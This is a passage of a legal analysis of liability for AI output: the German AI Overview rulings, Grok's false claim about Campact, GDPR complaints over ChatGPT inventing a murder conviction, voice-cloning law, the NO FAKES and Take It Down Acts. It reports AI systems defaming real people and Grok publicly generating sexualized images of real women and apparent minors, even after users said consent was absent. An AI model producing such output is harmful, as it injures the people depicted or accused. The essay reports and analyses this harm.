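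Under EU trademark law, a company uses a brand only if it actively controls the use and the brand forms part of its own commercial communication. An online marketplace operator doesn't use a brand merely because its sellers do. The Berlin judges held that Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content, and that no reasonable user would connect its search service with the perfumes in the answers. Advertisements for imitations sometimes appeared above the Overview, but this didn't change the result. The competition claim failed because Google and a perfume company are not competitors. Google received no payment for naming the sellers in its answers, and any boost to their sales was a side effect.

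German law firms quickly compared the two rulings. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents them as an emerging debate, and SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) finds essentially the same core question in both, namely when a platform must treat AI output as its own statement. The rulings are only partly alike in this respect. A fashion magazine that recommends a cheap substitute for a famous perfume is making its own statement, but it isn't using the brand to sell its own goods. Google could likewise be the speaker in Munich and still win in Berlin.

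The outcomes are therefore compatible, but the two courts described the same product very differently.

| Point | LG München I | LG Berlin II |
|---|---|---|
| What an Overview is | New statements that go beyond the search results | A new format for search results |
| What users expect | An answer they have no particular reason to check | A summary of other sites, with no content of Google's own |
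| What determines the text | Algorithms that only Google can influence | The third-party information that fits the query |
| Effect of the links | They don't excuse a false statement | They help users see that the content comes from others |

Part of the difference comes from the facts. In the Berlin case, other websites had already compared the perfumes with their imitations, while in the Munich case no website had linked the publishers to the scam. A later court could therefore hold Google responsible only for what its system adds. If an Overview accurately repeated a false accusation from a blog, the Berlin reasoning would favor Google, at least until someone complained. The Munich judges would probably rule against Google, because they held that it had adopted even the claims that might have come from customer reviews once its system had put them in its own words.

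The Munich court's account of the technology is better. The Berlin judges noted that Google's system generates each answer afresh and that users can't be sure of getting the same answer again, but held that the content depends exclusively on which third-party information fits the query. If the same query can produce different answers from the same sources, the system must be contributing something to the content. The Berlin ruling does not decide what Google must do after a complaint, because the claimant expressly excluded that issue.

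Both rulings came from first-instance courts in urgent proceedings, so neither binds other judges. Connor reported in June that Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling. As of early December 2026, the appeal court does not appear to have ruled. German law allows no further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in urgent proceedings, so that court can decide the question only if someone brings a full lawsuit.

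### Grok's public posts

An operator has fewer arguments available when its chatbot posts in public. xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users from its own account on the social network X, falsely posted that Campact, a German campaigning association, received government money. According to *Campact v. XAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the association learned of the statement because the exchange was publicly visible on X. On September 23, 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI (LG Hamburg, 2025). The company must now ensure that Grok no longer makes the claim, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported.

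According to Hogan Lovells, the court accepted jurisdiction over an American company because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. It did not rely on X and Grok being available in Germany. An American judge might well have found that a false claim about receiving public money isn't defamatory. But such a claim attacks the independence of a group that campaigns on political issues, and in Germany a false factual claim can violate a claimant's rights without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

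### Accuracy and erasure under data protection law

Individuals in the EU can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay (Article 5(1)(d)). Article 16 gives people a right to correction, and Article 17 a right to erasure in certain circumstances, with an exception for freedom of expression. Individuals can complain to a data protection authority for free, or have a nonprofit do so for them. The authority can order changes and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

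The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a GDPR complaint against OpenAI in 2024 because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a person. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. The GDPR has no exception for systems that their makers cannot correct, although the word "reasonable" in its accuracy rule gives OpenAI some room to argue.

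noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which it sent to the Norwegian data protection authority in March of that year, is about a far worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. As Fortune (2025) reported, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third and was sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened. The complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model, which means adjusting it with further training. The Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending about 20 months after filing it.

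The evidence has gaps. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that noyb had released a screenshot but not the whole conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. The site tried five chatbots, including ChatGPT, and none repeated the story. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was switched off and the answer could be reproduced in other accounts, but noyb has not published proof. ChatGPT can now search the web, which noyb thinks is why it no longer produces the accusation.

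Still, the GDPR claim gives Holmen one great advantage, because the accuracy rule applies even if no third party sees the result. A defamation claim would probably fail for lack of publication, since as far as anyone has shown, only he received that answer.

It is less clear what an authority could order. OpenAI can delete a stored chat, but the model could still generate the accusation again. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, took the view that some models contain personal data and others don't. Judges in Munich and London faced much the same question about lyrics and photographs. A filter may be enough if Holmen's data is only in the outputs, but he has a better argument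 for retraining if it is in the model. Either way, a task force of the same board concluded in 2024 that warning users about ChatGPT's unreliability was useful but not enough to satisfy the rule.

Companies cannot use this route, because the GDPR protects only natural persons, as LG München I held. Sole traders can complain because they are natural persons, and the EU Court of Justice held in 2010 that a company can invoke data protection if its official name identifies an individual. The EU's AI Act didn't help the publishers either, since LG München I found that it offered at most a complaint to a market surveillance authority.

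### Serious harm in England

The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a person claiming compensation under the GDPR must prove some damage, but that it need not reach any particular level. In English law, by contrast, a statement is defamatory under the Defamation Act 2013 only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a business, this means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that judges must consider the statement's actual effect as well as the meaning of its words.

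A chatbot's answer to one stranger will usually fail this test. An answer to the promoter of Tarrant's next tour might pass it if the promoter believed the accusation and cancelled the tour. The Munich publishers would have needed evidence that they had lost sales or probably would, which they were not asked for in Germany.

A claimant who passes the test has an easier case than in the United States, because public figures don't have to prove actual malice and the defendant must prove that the statement is true. The speaker's intention has been irrelevant since 1910, when the House of Lords upheld a verdict against a newspaper over a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones. The newspaper argued that it had invented the character, but a real barrister had the same name, and some of his acquaintances thought the sketch was about him. A chatbot does much the same thing when it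 attaches an invented crime to a real person's name.

It is uncertain whether an AI provider counts as the publisher of its system's answers. In 2009 Mr Justice Eady held that Google did not publish the snippets in its search results, because they appeared automatically and nobody at Google had any input into their wording. An AI provider would certainly cite that case, but the claimant could reply that a snippet reproduces somebody else's page, while the provider's own system composes an answer. The 2013 Act also stops claims against anyone other than the author, editor or publisher of a statement, unless suing one of those people isn't reasonably practicable. If a model wrote the statement, there may be nobody else to sue, so English judges could use this exception to close the gap that worried the Munich judges. No English court seems to have decided such a claim yet.

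### Canada and Australia

Canadian claimants don't generally have to prove serious harm. Once they have shown that someone published a defamatory statement about them, the law presumes that the words were false and did damage. This helps the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in his claim against Google. The First Nation that cancelled his concert is also an unusually good witness to publication.

In *Crookes v Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a hyperlink alone does not publish the page it leads to. The majority added that someone who repeats the defamatory content when presenting the link does publish it. An AI Overview restates content in its own text, so Google would have trouble arguing that it is a mere link. Canada also has a defense of responsible communication on matters of public interest, but it requires diligence in checking the facts, so Google would have to explain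 what checking took place before the Overview appeared.

Canadian decision makers are unlikely to treat a chatbot as the speaker. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a complaint from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay the passenger.

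In Australia, *Google v Defteros* (2022) protects ordinary search results. The High Court held by five judges to two that Google had not published a newspaper article by listing a link to it. Several states have since added an exemption for search results that merely identify a webpage by its title, link, an extract or an image. A generated summary doesn't fit that description, so Google would probably have to defend an AI Overview without the exemption.

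Most Australian states now also require serious harm, and the claimant must send a "concerns notice" before suing, which gives the publisher 28 days to offer amends. Brian Hood, the mayor whose name ChatGPT later would not output, sent one to OpenAI in March 2023. ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted for his part in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. A later version no longer repeated the accusation, and he dropped the matter in 2024, so no judge decided whether OpenAI had published it.

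## Rights in a person's face and voice when a model makes the copy

A defamation claim requires a false statement, but someone can copy a voice without making one. Suppose a fan uses a voice-cloning program to make a clip of Dora Tarrant singing a lullaby she never recorded, labels it as AI and posts it for free. Nobody who hears it will think worse of her. Her complaint is that a stranger is using her voice without asking, and in the United States that complaint falls under the right of publicity.

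### What a publicity claimant has to show

Under California common law, a claimant must show that the defendant used their identity without consent, gained a commercial or other advantage from it, and caused them harm. New York's statute covers only uses for advertising or trade.

Plaintiffs can usually show easily that a copy identifies them, because judges don't require a name or a photograph. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit let Vanna White, who turns the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, sue Samsung over an advertisement in which a robot in a blond wig stood beside a letter board. A good clone of a person's voice identifies that person far more clearly than the robot identified White.

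If the fan plays the lullaby only to his daughter, Tarrant has no realistic claim, because he gained no advantage the law recognizes and caused her no loss. Once he posts it he gains listeners, which might be enough of an advantage to support a claim in California. In New York she would probably lose, because he isn't selling or advertising anything. He would also have a free speech defense. The California Supreme Court held in 2001, in a case about drawings of the Three Stooges on T-shirts, that artists are protected if they transform a celebrity's likeness into something new. The clone's realism weakens this defense, because a copy that could pass for Tarrant adds little to her voice, though he could point out that the song is new.

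The company that sells the cloning program will argue that it never used Tarrant's identity, because it sells the same subscription to everyone and the fan chose the singer. That argument is strong if the fan uploaded a sample of her voice. The sample could be short, since Microsoft researchers showed in 2023 that a model could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording. The argument is weaker if he only typed her name, because the program could produce her voice from a name only if the company had trained it on her recordings. Even then, it is possible that no employee knew she was among the thousands of singers in the data. California's statute requires knowing use, so Tarrant would do better under the judge-made claim, and better still if she had written to the company first.

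### Why copyright does not protect a voice

Copyright covers works fixed in a recording, a page or a file, so it protects Tarrant's album but not her voice, which exists whether or not she records anything. The law already lets people imitate a recording, so a clone that reproduces none of the recorded sounds copies nothing she or her label owns.

Federal copyright law displaces state claims that are really copyright claims under another name. In Bette Midler's 1988 case against Ford, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that copyright doesn't cover a voice, so her state claim survived. In 2006 the same court rejected a publicity claim by the singer Debra Laws, whose record company had licensed part of an old recording of hers for a Jennifer Lopez song. The court held that copyright displaced the claim because she was really objecting to the use of the recording. A label that owns a singer's recordings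 may therefore be able to license them to an AI company over her objection, unless her contract prevents it.

Midler's case remains the best precedent for people whose voices a machine has imitated. Her manager turned down a request from Ford's advertising agency for her to sing in a commercial. The agency had permission to use the song, so it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The court held that a company commits a tort if it deliberately imitates a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency. Tom Waits won more than $2 million from Frito-Lay over a similar imitation in a corn chip commercial.

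Scarlett Johansson might have had a claim under the *Midler* rule in 2024. She had turned down OpenAI's request to voice ChatGPT, and when the company demonstrated a new model that May, she and many listeners thought its voice, called Sky, sounded like hers. OpenAI replied that it had hired another actress before approaching Johansson. It withdrew the voice, and nobody sued. A claim would have depended on whether OpenAI's staff meant to imitate her, which emails and casting notes can prove. If a general model drifted toward a famous voice without anyone intending it, there would be no casting notes to show intent. The rule also doesn't protect the many performers who make a living from voices that the public doesn't know by name.

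### *Lehrman v. Lovo*, claim by claim

The performers Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo in the Southern District of New York, and the 2025 opinion is the most detailed American ruling on cloned voices so far. They had sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. By their account, the buyers were working for Lovo and had promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the opinion a "useful map", and it does show how many laws a performer can try before finding one that covers a cloned voice.

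| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Went forward | A recognizable clone is a use of the person's voice, and the law covers the living |
| State consumer protection law | Went forward | Lovo allegedly misled people about its rights in the voices |
| Breach of contract | Went forward | Lovo allegedly broke its promises about the recordings |
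| Copyright in Sage's own recordings | Went forward | Lovo allegedly played them in public, beyond what she had licensed |
| Copyright, for training the model | Dismissed | The complaint didn't explain how the training infringed |
| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | The law permits imitation of recorded sounds |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors sold their voices as a service; the voices didn't tell buyers who made a product |

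The judge also dismissed claims for fraud, conversion (taking someone's property), unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

Lovo's main defense to the Civil Rights Law claim relied on a 2020 New York law that gave the heirs of dead performers rights over digital replicas. Lovo argued that living people must therefore have no such rights. That reading would have had the strange result that Lehrman's heirs could object to a clone of his voice after his death, but he could not object while alive. Oetken answered that the older sections of the Civil Rights Law already protected living people.

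The argument over timing may matter more to other claimants. Lovo said the actors had missed a one-year deadline to sue. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the judge rejected this because the model was arguably copying the voices again each time it generated a new clip. By that reasoning, the deadline can't expire while a company is still selling the clone. This is fair to performers, who often learn of a clone years after the recording session. Providers will dislike it, since they can still be sued in 2030 over a voice they licensed badly in 2020.

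Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) emphasizes that the actors gained little from federal copyright and trademark law and much from state law. Lovo's alleged choice of their two voices in particular also helped them considerably, because it made use and commercial purpose easy to show. Tarrant, whose voice a general model produced at one user's request, could cite the ruling to show that a clone is a use of the voice, but not that the provider is the one using it.

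### Tennessee, California and New York

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, addresses the provider directly. Its definition of a voice includes a simulation, so a Tennessee claimant doesn't need the *Midler* rule. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* points out that the same wording covers human impersonators. The Act also added two kinds of defendant. One is anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person hasn't authorized it. The other is anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness, also knowing that the person hasn't authorized it (Tennessee General Assembly, *Tennessee 2023 HB2091 Chaptered*).

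Neither provision requires a commercial purpose. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, an online guide to these laws, concludes that only the First Amendment appears to limit the two provisions. The fan who posted a free lullaby could therefore be liable in Tennessee, though he would have a defense in New York.

The tool provision applies most clearly to small, specialized products. Hobbyists train voice models on one singer's records and share them as files under the singer's name, and a person who uploads a "Dora Tarrant" model fits the description. A chatbot that can also sing almost certainly doesn't. A service that clones whatever voice its customer supplies is harder to classify, because its main function is to copy particular people's voices but it isn't designed to copy any one person's. Wilson Sonsini notes that it remains to be seen how judges will read the provision's wording. If they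 require a tool to be aimed at the claimant, the provision will cover the hobbyist but not a cloning company with millions of customers. If they don't, companies that clone voices for people who have lost their own to illness will have to check that every customer has permission to use the voice, which some already do.

California and New York have legislated mainly on performers' contracts and on replicas of the dead. Since January 2025, both states have refused to enforce certain contract terms that let an employer or client use a digital replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person. California won't enforce such a term if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. Another California law lets the heirs of a dead celebrity recover at least $10,000 from anyone who puts an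 unauthorized replica of the celebrity in a film or recording, with exceptions for news, parody and documentaries. The contract laws would have helped Lehrman and Sage before they sold their recordings, but none of these laws helps a living singer who has signed no contract and whose voice a stranger clones.

### Denmark's right against imitation

Denmark's government wants to give everyone, famous or not, a right against realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. Culture minister Zenia Stampe put a bill to parliament on October 8, 2026, and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). Earlier drafts had starting dates of March 31 and then July 1, 2026.

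The bill would forbid people to share an imitation without consent, regardless of profit, fame, reputation, or who or what made the copy. Tarrant could use it against the fan's lullaby, and probably would not have to be Danish, since an earlier draft covered foreign nationals. She could not use it against a chatbot that imitated her in a private conversation, because nobody would have shared the imitation. Performers would get an additional right over imitations of their performances.

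The Danish bill is aimed mainly at hosts. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosts to accept complaints about illegal material, but the person complaining has to explain why it is illegal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the bill as a firmer legal basis for those complaints. At present, a Danish teacher who finds a fake video of herself has to work out whether it breaches privacy law, data protection law or something else, then persuade a moderator. Under the bill, she could write that the video is a realistic imitation of her and that she never agreed to it. Both facts are easy to state, and she would not have to find the uploader. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, which covers an earlier draft, explains that the remedies were civil rather than criminal, so the police would not be involved.

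Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill exempts satire, parody and social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Stampe told reporters that somebody had turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her speaking, and that she considered it a violation even if it ended with the word "satire". She expects the courts to decide what the exemption covers and concedes that this will be hard. But the host will decide first, when it receives a complaint, and most people who upload a joke about a minister will not go to court to have it restored.

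Some European lawyers also object to the form of the right. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) points out that Europeans have traditionally treated voice and image as personality rights, which protect people and cannot be transferred. Denmark would place them beside copyright, among rights that owners can trade. A young actor who needs a job is much easier to persuade to license her face than to give up her privacy, so a law against deepfakes could have the odd effect of making it easier for a studio to acquire the right to copy her face. A rule like California's on vague replica contracts would address much of this concern and would fit easily into the Danish scheme.

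### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, the main American proposal, would also create an intellectual property right for everyone. Individuals and companies would be liable for producing or distributing an unauthorized digital replica of someone's voice or visual likeness (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. Representatives María Elvira Salazar and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, have introduced a matching bill in the House (Office of Rep. Salazar, *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

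Under the bill as introduced in April 2025, which the committee has since amended, the person depicted holds the right and can license it but not sell it. An adult's license lasts at most ten years. After death the right passes to heirs, who can keep it for up to 70 years if they go on using it. A company that provides a tool is liable only if the tool is designed primarily to make replicas of specifically identified people without permission, is marketed for that, or has little other commercial use. This test is close to Tennessee's and would not cover most general-purpose models.

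The bill would give hosts a safe harbor similar to the one in copyright law, with an added duty known as "stay-down". After a valid notice, a host would have to remove the replica and also use a digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file, to find and remove other uploads of the same material. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody. It would count as an intellectual property law, so Section 230 would not shield hosts from it. State replica laws that existed before January 2, 2025, including Tennessee's, would remain in place.

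In April 2023 an anonymous producer released a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and it drew millions of plays in days. Nobody owns a voice under copyright law, so their label's takedown notice to YouTube relied on a few seconds of sampled audio at the start of the track, a producer's signature tag. Without the tag, the label would have had no obvious notice to send. Cases like this are why performers want the NO FAKES Act. Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* describes the bill as the first comprehensive federal protection against such replicas, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supports it too. Mitch Glazier, who heads the record companies' trade association, says 92 percent of consumers worry about deepfakes, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). That figure doesn't show that consumers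 support any particular way of removing them.

The better argument for the bill is that it would help ordinary people. A nurse whose ex-husband clones her voice to embarrass her may live in a state that gives her no remedy, and her voice has no commercial value for a publicity claim to protect. The bill would give her the same notice form as a celebrity like Drake.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the 2025 text mainly because of how it would be enforced. The fingerprinting requirement would oblige every host to run a filter, which large platforms already own and small forums would have to buy. The bill would also let a claimant get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous uploader before a judge had considered whether the claim had merit. The group also expected the provision on tools to frighten developers whose software has many lawful uses.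 The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, also oppose the bill. Amy Bos of NetChoice told reporters that it gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, which puts the maximum penalty at $750,000.

The extent of over-removal would depend on what a host's filter looks for. A fingerprint finds copies of one file, so it makes few outright mistakes, but it will also match a news report that plays the fake to debunk it. It will miss a new clip of Tarrant singing the same lullaby, because generating the song again produces a different file. Hosts that fear penalties may therefore search for the voice itself. Suppose a site receives a million audio clips a day, of which 200 contain an unauthorized clone of Tarrant. A detector that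 catches 95 percent of the clones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else would remove 190 clones and about 1,000 innocent clips, so more than four in five removals would be mistakes. The innocent clips would include her own records and recordings of impressionists and people who happen to sound like her.

The sponsors can reply that the bill requires only the fingerprint, and that people who knowingly send false notices would have to pay. The copyright version of that penalty has deterred almost nobody, as Stephanie Lenz's long fight with Universal showed. A simpler fix would be to let hosts keep their safe harbor when they leave up a clip that plausibly falls within one of the exceptions, and leave the claimant to sue the poster. Performers would face slower removal in cases where the clip may be lawful, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

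Some senators want changes too. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free speech concerns when the committee met, and that Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms. LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's vote as the bill's latest step. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

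### The performer who resembles nobody

Each of these laws protects an identifiable person. In September 2025 Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch actress and producer, presented Tilly Norwood, a young woman her company had generated with AI and hoped to place in films. SAG-AFTRA protested that Norwood was built from the work of countless performers who had neither agreed nor been paid. That broadly describes how image and video generators learn. But if the face is a blend of thousands, no performer can identify it as their own, so a publicity claim fails at its first element. A defamation claim also fails, because the character doesn't refer to a real person. A photographer whose pictures were in the training data may have a copyright claim over the copying, but the actor in a photograph usually doesn't own its copyright.

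Briony Monroe, a Scottish actress, said she recognized her own face and mannerisms in Norwood. The company denied it and said it had created the character from scratch. A court would need to know whether other people also recognize her in the character and what prompts the staff typed. A prompt asking for somebody who looked like Monroe would be as damaging as the instruction Ford's agency gave Midler's backing singer. Her case is much weaker if there was no such prompt and the likeness is a coincidence, because human actors often resemble one another by chance.

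Performers have tried to address the remaining cases through contracts and disclosure. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the studios requires a producer to notify the union before casting a synthetic performer in a role that a person would otherwise play, and to bargain over it. The agreement requires an actor's consent only if the producer prompts with the actor's name and a main facial feature, and the result clearly shows that feature. New York now requires advertisers who knowingly use a synthetic performer to disclose it, and the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that. The money goes to the state, and the duty doesn't cover films.

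Actors would like more, and some have proposed a levy that producers would pay whenever they use an invented performer. The argument for it is that the industry is saving on wages by using a product made from its employees' past work. But a levy isn't a right in anybody's face, and calling it one would cause trouble, because if people could object to a character that resembles none of them, they could object to any new competitor, including a human who had learned by watching their films. A legislature that wants to support actors can tax the studios and share out the money without deciding which actors an invented performer such as Tilly Norwood resembles.

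Van der Velden's position is not very secure either. American copyright doesn't cover the parts of a picture that a program devised, so a rival who copied an unedited image of Norwood might not infringe any copyright. It would be riskier for the rival to use Norwood's name to sell a film, because the name of a real person or an invented character can be a trademark.

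## Removal of sexual deepfakes

Victims of voice cloning depend on state law, but since May 2025 a federal law has covered people whose faces appear in fake sexual images. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) recounts that in October 2023 classmates of two American high school students ran the students' public photographs through "nudify" programs, which make a clothed person appear naked. The students' families took the matter to Congress. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, without consent and created a procedure for removing them.

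### The crime

The Act punishes anyone who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. A digital forgery is an intimate image that software created or altered and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The Act borrows an older federal definition of "intimate" that requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini does not qualify, even if it humiliates her.

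If the person in the image is an adult, prosecutors must also show four things:

- She didn't consent to the publication. Consent to the making of the image isn't enough.
- She hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image isn't a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to harm her, or the publication did harm her.

If the person is a minor, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish is also a crime. Older and much harsher laws on sexual abuse images of children also punish making and possessing them.

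The definition of a forgery expressly includes images made with AI, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program drew the picture. A person still commits the crime only if they publish the image knowing what it is.

### The removal request

Since May 19, 2026, a "covered platform" has had to give people a way to ask for removal. The term covers websites and apps that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for material from their users, as well as any service that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images as part of its business. Email, internet access providers and sites that mainly show material chosen by their own staff are exempt. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reads the definition as covering messaging and gaming services as well as social media, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

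A valid request must be written and signed. It must include contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person depicted believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. It should also include any information that helps the platform check this. A representative can send the request for her. Unlike a copyright notice, the request requires no statement under penalty of perjury, and she doesn't need to own the copyright.

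The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

The Act doesn't let the requester sue a platform that ignores her. She can complain to the FTC, which treats a failure to "reasonably comply" like a breach of its consumer protection rules. The penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) lists X among more than a dozen companies that received letters before the deadline. Newsroom America reported that the FTC sent warnings to a dozen websites the day after the deadline.

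### Three ways the same image can appear

Suppose a program makes a realistic nude picture of Dora Tarrant, and a user posts it on a video site. The Act was written for this situation and handles it well. The user has knowingly published a forgery, and the site must remove it within 48 hours of Tarrant's request. If the user generates and posts a slightly different picture, Tarrant has to send another request, because the site only has to search for identical copies.

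If a chatbot gives the picture to the user in a private conversation and it goes no further, the user has received it without publishing it. A prosecutor could argue that the provider published it to the user, since one reader is enough for publication in defamation law, but the Act doesn't define "publish" and judges read criminal statutes narrowly. Probably nobody at the provider knew about the picture, either. The removal duty is also unlikely to apply, because a one-to-one chat isn't a forum. A service built for undressing people is more likely to fall under that duty, since it could count as a business that makes such images available, but Tarrant can't ask it to remove a picture she doesn't know exists.

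Finally, suppose the chatbot has its own account on a social network and posts the picture there in reply to a user's public request. Tarrant can use the removal procedure, because it applies to any intimate image "published on the covered platform", whoever posted it. The criminal offence is harder to apply. A prosecutor could plausibly treat the user as the publisher, because the user asked in public and knew where the answer would appear. The company would be guilty only if it published knowingly, and knowing in general that the account posts such pictures is weak grounds for convicting it over one of them. Once Tarrant complains, the company knows about that picture and must delete it, but the Act doesn't require it to stop the chatbot from making another.

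| How the image appears | Crime of publishing | 48-hour removal |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts it | Applies to the user | Applies |
| A chatbot gives it privately to the person who asked | Probably applies to nobody | Probably doesn't apply |
| A chatbot's own account posts it | Arguably applies to the user who asked; hard to apply to the company | Applies to that image and identical copies |

### What Grok produced

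Grok did the last of these on a large scale. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, citing Virginia's lawsuit, that Grok's image generation and editing features were released to all users in December 2025. A user could tell Grok to change the clothes in a photograph somebody else had posted on X, and the result would appear as a public post.

The first estimates came from the research group AI Forensics, which collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2 percent as appearing to be 18 or younger. A model's age estimates from pictures are rough, and this category can include 18-year-olds,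 who are adults in American law.

The most quoted figure for child sexual abuse images that users generated and spread on X is 23,000, which Vergnolle (2026) gives as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over eleven days. The group found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children and scaled up. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, so calling 23,000 a minimum is too strong. The group also counted images of revealing clothing such as swimwear as sexualized, which is a wider category than illegal abuse material, and it didn't look at the prompts. By the same method, it estimated about 3 million sexualized images in total.

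Neither study shows how many of the images meet the Take It Down Act's definition. Many showed people in bikinis or underwear, and a woman who found such a picture of herself on X had no right under the Act to have it removed.

xAI, which now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, changed Grok in stages. In January it stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images on X. Virginia's complaint argues that this "simply made that generation profitable". By January 15 X had told the British regulator Ofcom that it had measures to prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, Ofcom (2026) reported. X also said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). That promise is worth little in a place that punishes only publication.

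Despite these measures, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when the user said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Virginia alleges that the separate Grok app and website kept producing such images, and that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent". The company blames "bad actors" who got around its safeguards and says it tightened protections promptly.

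### Who has sued or investigated, and under which law

The Take It Down Act has played a small part in the aftermath because its removal duty began four months after the episode and state attorneys general cannot enforce it. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, attorneys general from 35 states and territories sent xAI a joint letter asking it to delete the images, act against the users who made them and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their posts. MLex's *X Corp.'s Grok under investigation by California AG* (2026) reported that California's attorney general opened an investigation in January.

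The public lawsuits rely on consumer protection law. The City of Baltimore (2026) sued in March under a local ordinance, and Virginia and Oregon followed on November 23. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that both states accuse the companies of misleading people about the safeguards, and that Oregon also calls it an unlawful trade practice to offer the tool without adequate ones. Virginia can ask for up to $2,500 per willful violation and Oregon for up to $25,000. These claims concern what the company promised and how it designed the product, so no court has to decide who published a particular picture or whether anyone at xAI knew about it. But the penalties go to the state, not to the women in the pictures, though Virginia is also seeking restitution for consumers.

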